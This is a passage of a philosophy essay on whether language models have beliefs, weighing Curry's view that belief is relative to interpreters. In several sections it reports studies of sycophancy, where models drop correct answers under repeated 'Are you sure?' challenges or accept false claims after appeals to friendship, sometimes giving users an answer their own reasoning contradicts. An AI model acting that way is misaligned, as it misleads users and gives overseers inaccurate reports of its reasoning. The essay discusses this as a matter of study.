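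This would matter less if very different networks learned the same categories. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. They gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. More capable language models matched the vision models better, but the best matches scored only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means every item has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

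Later tests have supported part of the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate one model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent whole texts, into another's without any examples of the same text in both. This would be very hard if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. However, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) showed that common measures of similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores even without real agreement. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

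That is encouraging for Lewis, who ties naturalness to resemblance. If networks with different designs and training data group the same things together, the grouping is probably not a quirk of one network. But most of these networks learn from pictures people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, so their groupings may reflect our interests as well as the structure of the world. In any case, for Lewis, their agreement could only be evidence that a property is natural, not what makes it natural.

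### Is belief itself natural?

So far the question has been whether the things a system has beliefs about are natural. We can also ask whether believing is itself natural, and the two answers can differ. Being an electron is a highly natural property, but a physicist and a language model that both believe something about electrons might have nothing important in common except that we describe them in the same way.

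Poslajko denies that belief is a natural property in Lewis's sense. As Mölder explains, Poslajko uses three marks of such a property: things that have it are objectively similar, it figures in causal explanations, and it is suitably related to the fundamental properties. Poslajko argues that belief has none of these marks. He still accepts that there are beliefs and that we often attribute them truly, but only because the ordinary conditions for using the word are easy to meet. We usually go by what people do and say. He thinks we are mistaken to infer that an attribution picks out an inner state that causes the behaviour, and that we should revise the concept to remove that inference.

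Mölder agrees that beliefs are not natural properties, but he doesn't think this requires us to revise the ordinary concept, which may never have committed us to much. He also allows explanations that mention beliefs. If one succeeds, it indicates that some process in the brain is producing the behaviour, even though the belief isn't an additional cause. One could likewise say that a successful explanation of a chatbot's answer by its beliefs indicates that some process in its network is producing the answer.

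People once had different ideas about gold, but they were all talking about the same metal, and some of them were wrong. If belief were natural in the same way, the word "belief" might refer to one underlying state, and the priest or the deacon could be wrong about whether the parishioner was in it. If Poslajko is right, there is no such state to settle their disagreement. A chatbot's users and auditors could then agree that its beliefs are about bridges, not some grue-like variant of bridges, and still mean different things when they say it believes a bridge is safe.

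## Accepting that belief is relative to interpreters

Curry holds that a belief exists only in relation to an interpreter's conception of it. So a chatbot's users and auditors can know all the same facts about it, disagree about whether it believes a bridge is safe, and both be right.

### What an interpreter can get wrong

In Curry's parable, the priest and the deacon agree about the parishioner's dispositions but not about whether she believes in the resurrection, so they would counsel her differently. The deacon, who expects the faithful to accept the Church's teaching with docility, thinks she lacks the belief and would try to give it to her, while the priest thinks she already has it and would try to strengthen it.

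For Curry, a conception of belief is a picture of how someone with a given belief tends to act, think and feel. People have the belief, relative to an interpreter, if their dispositions fit that interpreter's picture well enough. The parishioner has her own conception too, so she has beliefs relative to herself as well as to the priest and the deacon. Curry doesn't treat her view of what she believes as final, because people are often wrong about their own attitudes.

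Interpreters can still be wrong, as Curry shows with the case of Nadia and George. George wants to impress Nadia, his new boss, so he denounces factory farming and refuses meat whenever she is there. Nadia concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. But her own conception of that belief includes avoiding meat in private and sincerely condemning factory farming, and George does neither, so her attribution is false by her own standard. George would lack the belief, relative to her conception, even if she had never thought about the matter. Curry thus avoids Poslajko's choice between an ideal interpreter and one who can't be wrong.

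In the relativism objection, everything an interpreter brings to a case counts as background knowledge. On Curry's view, however, two conflicting attributions can both be true only if the interpreters have different conceptions of belief. Someone who attributes a belief to a language model without knowing how it behaves in other conversations is in Nadia's position and may be mistaken.

The view therefore may not make both A and B right, since they may have the same conception of what a credence is. Assigning the fraud detector a credence of 0.43 and A's costs fits that conception as well as assigning it a credence of 0.75 and B's costs. Curry could say that the detector's credence is indeterminate relative to their shared conception, but then it would be indeterminate for both of them, rather than 0.43 for A and 0.75 for B.

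### The raspberry and the bear

Curry compares belief with colour. Suppose a ripe raspberry looks dull red to a person and brighter to a black bear, and both have seen it in many lights and from many angles. Curry argues that no standard could prove that either has misperceived it. The raspberry is dull relative to the person's visual system and bright relative to the bear's. The bear's colour vision helps her find more raspberries among the leaves, which makes it more useful than the person's, but not more accurate. Similarly, the priest's conception of belief might be better for running a parish, but that wouldn't make the deacon's attribution false.

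Even if colours are relative, the person can find out what colour the raspberry has for the bear. Similarly, the priest can come to see that the parishioner lacks the belief as the deacon conceives it. But the deacon can also change his conception of belief, and the priest can give him reasons to, whereas nobody can decide to see a raspberry as a bear does. So we can ask which conception an interpreter ought to have, a question that hardly arises for colour vision. Curry accepts the question but treats it as a practical one that doesn't affect whether the deacon's present attribution is true.

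### How much conceptions of belief vary

Curry's view would matter little if everyone had the same conception of belief. He cites Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith, who argue that culture strongly affects how people learn to think about beliefs. The capacity to attribute beliefs develops at different rates in different cultures, and some languages have far fewer words for mental states than others. Members of collectivist cultures are less likely than members of individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. Within a culture, people have more detailed conceptions of the beliefs of those they regard as part of their own group, sometimes only because they share a hobby.

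Most of this evidence is indirect. Two people may disagree about what someone believes because they conceive of the belief differently, or because one of them, like Nadia, has misjudged what the person would do. Spaulding, whom Curry quotes, says that interpreters with different goals take in different information and process it differently, and taking in different information could easily lead to mistakes like Nadia's. We need interpreters who agree about the person's dispositions to isolate a difference in conception.

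Curry takes a closer example from other philosophers: Juliet, an imaginary character with an implicit racial bias. Eric Schwitzgebel describes her as in between believing and not believing that Black students are intellectually inferior to white students. Tamar Gendler says she believes the students are equals but also has a contrary automatic response, which Gendler calls an "alief". Because Juliet is imaginary, neither philosopher can have overlooked a hidden fact about her. Researchers could look for the same kind of difference among interpreters of AI. They could show people a language model's full record on some question, ask them to predict its next answers, and then ask whether it believes what it said. People who made the same predictions but gave different verdicts would probably have different conceptions of belief.

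### A dilemma about norms

Davidson, Dennett and Mölder each appealed to a norm for how interpreters ought to interpret. Davidson's norm was intelligibility, Dennett's was prediction and Mölder's was community standards. Curry argues that interpretationists face relativity whether or not such norms help to determine what people believe.

Suppose they don't. A norm may then give the deacon a reason to change his conception, but what the parishioner believes relative to him depends on the conception he has now. Curry prefers this option. He allows that a sociologist could describe the typical conception in the parish, but he regards it as a summary of individual parishioners' conceptions.

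Now suppose norms do help determine what people believe. People attribute beliefs for many purposes, including judging one another and regulating one another's behavior, and different norms suit different purposes. The deacon's conception may be best for predicting which question the parishioner will ask next, and the priest's may be best for uniting the parish. If so, both attributions are true because each meets the norm for its own purpose.

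Dennett could reply that belief attribution is for prediction, since he thinks evolution designed it for that. Even if he is right about its origin, people now use it for many other things, and he would need a further reason to ignore those uses. The other half of the dilemma is easier to question. People once conceived of whales as fish, and we say they were wrong about whales, not that whales were fish relative to them. Someone's conception of belief might be wrong in the same way. But there was a fact about whales for those people to get wrong. If Poslajko is right that belief is not a natural property, it is much harder to say what the deacon's conception gets wrong.

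### A language model that changes its answer

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) describe language models that are inconsistent in much the way the parishioner is. They asked each model a question and then challenged its answer eight times in a row without offering any new evidence. One question was about where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. Qwen3-32B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, chose the option the researchers counted as correct, a place between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked, "Are you sure?", the model reached the same conclusion in its reasoning but changed its answer to "at all three sites", which added the tongue and the back wall of the throat.

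On two large sets of multiple-choice questions, when the model first gave a wrong answer under pressure, its reasoning still supported the correct one about half the time. With the reasoning mode switched off, that share fell to between 13% and 15%, and the model changed its answers more often. The researchers used a second language model as an independent judge, and its judgments matched their reading of the reasoning in 86% of the cases they checked where the reasoning supported one answer and the model gave another.

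Suppose that, before the challenge, the model had also relied on its first answer to tell a student where to look for swollen tonsils. It has asserted a claim, reasoned from it and dropped it under pressure. Three interpreters know all this, and they know what the model would do if anyone reran the conversation. An examiner thinks believing a claim is mainly being ready to give it as an answer. An engineer thinks it is mainly relying on the claim in reasoning. An auditor thinks a belief must also withstand pressure when there is no new evidence.

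| Interpreter | Did the model believe its first answer? | Does it still believe it after the challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | yes | no |
| Engineer | yes | yes |
| Auditor | no | no |

All three conceptions have some support. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, makes stability in the absence of new evidence one condition for what he calls belief*, which is belief without any requirement of consciousness. His other conditions include consistently affirming the claim when asked and drawing its obvious consequences, so he combines parts of all three conceptions. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, require only that a model endorse a claim, give reasons for it and draw inferences from it. They found that models meeting this test sometimes gave up even very basic claims. Some models accepted that Barcelona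 is the capital of Spain after the user appealed to their friendship. Sokol and colleagues took this as evidence that the claims were not *core* beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer a challenge, whereas the auditor would say that they weren't beliefs at all.

On Curry's view, the examiner, the engineer and the auditor can all be right in what they say about the tonsils. They can also agree that the model kept reaching its first answer in its reasoning but stopped giving it to the user, and they can agree on how often this happens. Each could also make Nadia's mistake. If the auditor had seen only the first answer and attributed a belief to the model, the attribution would have been false by the auditor's own conception of belief.

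They find it harder to agree about whether the model gave in or reconsidered. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that the same kind of challenge makes models abandon correct answers and fix wrong ones. When Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens in reply, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. When it had only 96 tokens, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Suppose a model is initially right 80% of the time and corrects 43% of its mistakes when challenged. Those corrections add 8.6 percentage points (0.2 × 0.43) to its accuracy, so it does better overall if it abandons fewer than about 11% of its correct answers. Changing an answer when challenged can therefore be a sensible policy, even if it goes wrong in a particular case.

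The auditor also has to decide whether a user's doubt is evidence. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" was enough to change between 4% and 11% of models' answers, and interprets this as models treating users' uncertainty as evidence against their own outputs. If doubt is evidence, the auditor can say that the model believed its first answer and then revised that belief. Two auditors with the same conception of belief could give different verdicts because they disagree about whether doubt is evidence, and Curry's view doesn't imply that both would be right.

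### Several notions of belief

Chalmers suspects that such disputes are partly verbal, and would probably replace the word "belief" with several terms, such as belief1 and belief2. Suppose belief1 is readiness to give something as an answer, and belief2 is reliance on it in reasoning. Then the tonsil model has lost belief1 and kept belief2, regardless of who interprets it. Chalmers adds that there can still be substantive disputes about which systems have each kind of belief. For example, the examiner and the engineer could disagree about whether the model's written reasoning led to its advice to the student. He also suggests that a model that gives no stable verdict may make different judgements at different times without having a stable belief.

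Curry (2023), in *Morgan’s Quaker gun and the species of belief*, also distinguishes attitudes of belief, which people attribute to one another in everyday life, from cognitive states of belief, which some scientists posit as working parts of a mind. Only the attitudes are relative to an interpreter, so if a language model has cognitive states of belief, it has them regardless of who interprets it.

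On Chalmers's approach, a system can have belief1 before anyone has thought of that notion, whereas Curry holds that a pattern of dispositions is an attitude of belief only in relation to an actual interpreter's conception. But Curry agrees that the dispositions can exist without an interpreter, so the two disagree only about whether those dispositions already amount to belief. The answer makes no difference to how the model behaves. This makes Curry's relativism easier to accept, but also less surprising, because it comes close to the claim that people use one word for different patterns.

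Curry could reply that conceptions of belief vary too finely for a short list of notions to capture. His conception of how a cat believes that it is dinner time involves whining and rubbing against legs, while his conception of how a person believes it involves complaining in words. On a more demanding conception, which requires the ability to think about time, his cats may not have the belief at all. People may likewise form a conception of how a chatbot believes something that doesn't require it to move around. We could number all these conceptions, but there would be too many to remember.

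### Does disagreement disappear?

If the examiner and the engineer are both right, it may seem that they never disagreed. Curry can answer that most everyday disputes about belief are about dispositions. For example, if a colleague had seen George eating a burger and disagreed with Nadia about what he believes, their dispute would be about his dispositions. People who agree about the dispositions can still disagree about which conception to use, and this can matter a great deal. A medical school that wants a reliable tutor should care about what the model tells students, while a developer who wants to repair the model should care that its reasoning was already correct, since teaching it more anatomy might not help.

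Curry compares this with disputes about race. Philosophers who accept the same empirical facts may call race an illusion if they define it by biological essences, or real if they define it by a history of discrimination. Some have suggested arguing instead about which definition best serves justice. Leighton takes a similar approach to the question of whether language models take part in language. He starts from what proponents of rival theories accept about the models, and asks whether each further requirement for taking part in language serves the purpose at hand.

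This leaves people with a disagreement, but not the one they usually think they are having. Someone who says that a chatbot doesn't believe its own answers normally means to contradict those who say it does, not to recommend a definition. Curry has to say that such people sometimes misunderstand their own dispute. This counts against the view, though only modestly if they would drop the dispute once they had spelled out what they meant.

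### Foolish conceptions

Curry imagines a priest who thinks that someone believes in the resurrection if they support the Alabama Crimson Tide, a football team, and don't laugh when the priest's toupee is askew. It would be absurd if this priest's attributions were true. Curry replies that people's conceptions of belief don't go wrong so badly. Nearly everyone has a conception of what it is to take the world to be some way, and people revise their conceptions, often under pressure from others, when those conceptions don't work.

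The reply is plausible as psychology, but it also limits the relativism. Whatever the priest thinks, the toupee test fails because it isn't a test for taking the world to be some way. Without this limit, Curry's theory would no longer be about belief.

A less absurd conception can pass this test. Suppose a user thinks that a chatbot believes whatever it states most confidently. The user is at least trying to capture how the chatbot takes the world to be, so Curry seems committed to saying that the user's attributions are true, even if the chatbot's behaviour keeps surprising the user. He would call the conception poor and advise the user to change it.

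Many foolish attributions are still false on this view, because people usually expect more of a believer than they check. Curry says he would be wrong to attribute a belief to his thermostat if he took it to be eager to tell people how cold it was. Someone who credits ELIZA with beliefs probably expects it to understand what they say, and is wrong for the same reason. The difficult case is an interpreter who expects almost nothing. If an animist's conception of wanting to reach the ground required only falling, a falling apple would want to reach the ground relative to that animist. Curry could exclude this conception only by setting a minimum standard for desire that doesn't depend on the interpreter, as he does for belief.

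### The interpreter's own mind

An interpreter's conception of belief seems to be part of the interpreter's mind. If the deacon has his conception only relative to a second interpreter, who has one only relative to a third, and so on, the series never ends, and nothing determines what the parishioner believes relative to the deacon.

Curry answers a related objection, that humans must have had beliefs before they evolved the capacity to interpret anyone. He thinks that when we imagine those early humans as believers, we apply our own conceptions to them. We can just as easily imagine that they had only dispositions, and that these became beliefs once people began to interpret one another. A belief can therefore be older than the conception it is relative to, just as an eclipse can have a date in a calendar invented after it happened.

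That answer takes present-day interpreters for granted, so it doesn't end the series, but Curry's distinction between attitudes and cognitive states can. The deacon's conception can be a capacity to sort people, shown in how he classifies parishioners, rather than an attitude of belief about belief. Curry thinks scientists can study such conceptions empirically. If the deacon has that capacity whoever is interpreting him, the series stops with him. Curry must then accept that some facts about interpreters' minds are not relative, which he can do consistently because he doesn't hold that every mental state is relative.

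### Pressure to agree

Curry expects the priest and the deacon to agree about most other parishioners, because the social pressures that Zawidzki describes make both believers and conceptions of belief more alike. AI developers exert a similar pressure on their systems. Sokol and colleagues found that some of the models they tested from February 2026 withstood challenges that had worked on models from October 2025. Smolin and Wilder likewise found that more capable models behaved more coherently. If a model's reasoning and answers came to match consistently, the examiner and the engineer would agree about it without changing their conceptions. If the model also withstood pressure, the auditor would agree with them.

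The pressure on interpreters is probably weaker when they interpret an AI system. Someone who talks to a chatbot alone has nobody to correct odd attributions of belief, and the chatbot may go along with them. If people understand the beliefs of outsiders more crudely, they may understand a machine's beliefs more crudely still. We therefore can't assume that conflicts between interpreters will be as rare as they are between people in one community.

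Shared work could change this. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that goes to the drawer where it last left some pills, after someone has moved them. The staff will naturally say it thinks the pills are still there, and anyone who described the robot very differently would confuse the others. Schwitzgebel expects people to find this way of talking so convenient that they eventually forget the asterisk in "belief*". Conceptions may therefore converge sooner for robots that people work beside than for chatbots they consult in private.

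### Dropping the word "belief"

The three interpreters could avoid relativity by reporting the tonsil model's dispositions without mentioning belief. They would list its answers, the conclusions in its reasoning, and how often each changes under pressure. This is often the best policy for an engineer repairing one fault, because the list contains everything the engineer needs and avoids a dispute over the word "belief".

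As a general policy, it has two drawbacks. The list would never be complete. In Schwitzgebel's example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will refuse to wear them, think less of a friend who does, and perhaps put them on to repel an unwanted suitor. We can infer that last disposition from the belief even if we have never considered it before, but we couldn't infer it from a list of what the person has done so far.

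It is also hard to describe the dispositions without interpreting them. Curry's priest and deacon agree on how the parishioner moves, but they also agree that she genuflects wholeheartedly, which is already an interpretation. Similarly, the three interpreters are already interpreting the model when they write that it "concluded" something or "gave in". They could record only tokens and probabilities, but few readers would learn much from that.

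Schwitzgebel also doubts that we could do without the word "belief" for long. If we kept it for people and used "schmelief" for creatures with the same dispositions but a different inner structure, we would soon want a third word for what the two had in common, and he thinks it would be the most useful of the three. This argument is strongest where all the usual dispositions occur together. The tonsil model has some and lacks others, so any single word is likely to mislead. An interpreter who wants to keep "belief" can say that the model still believed its first answer in the sense that it kept reaching that answer in its reasoning. This description is no less exact than the list, and it gives a reader some idea of what to expect next.
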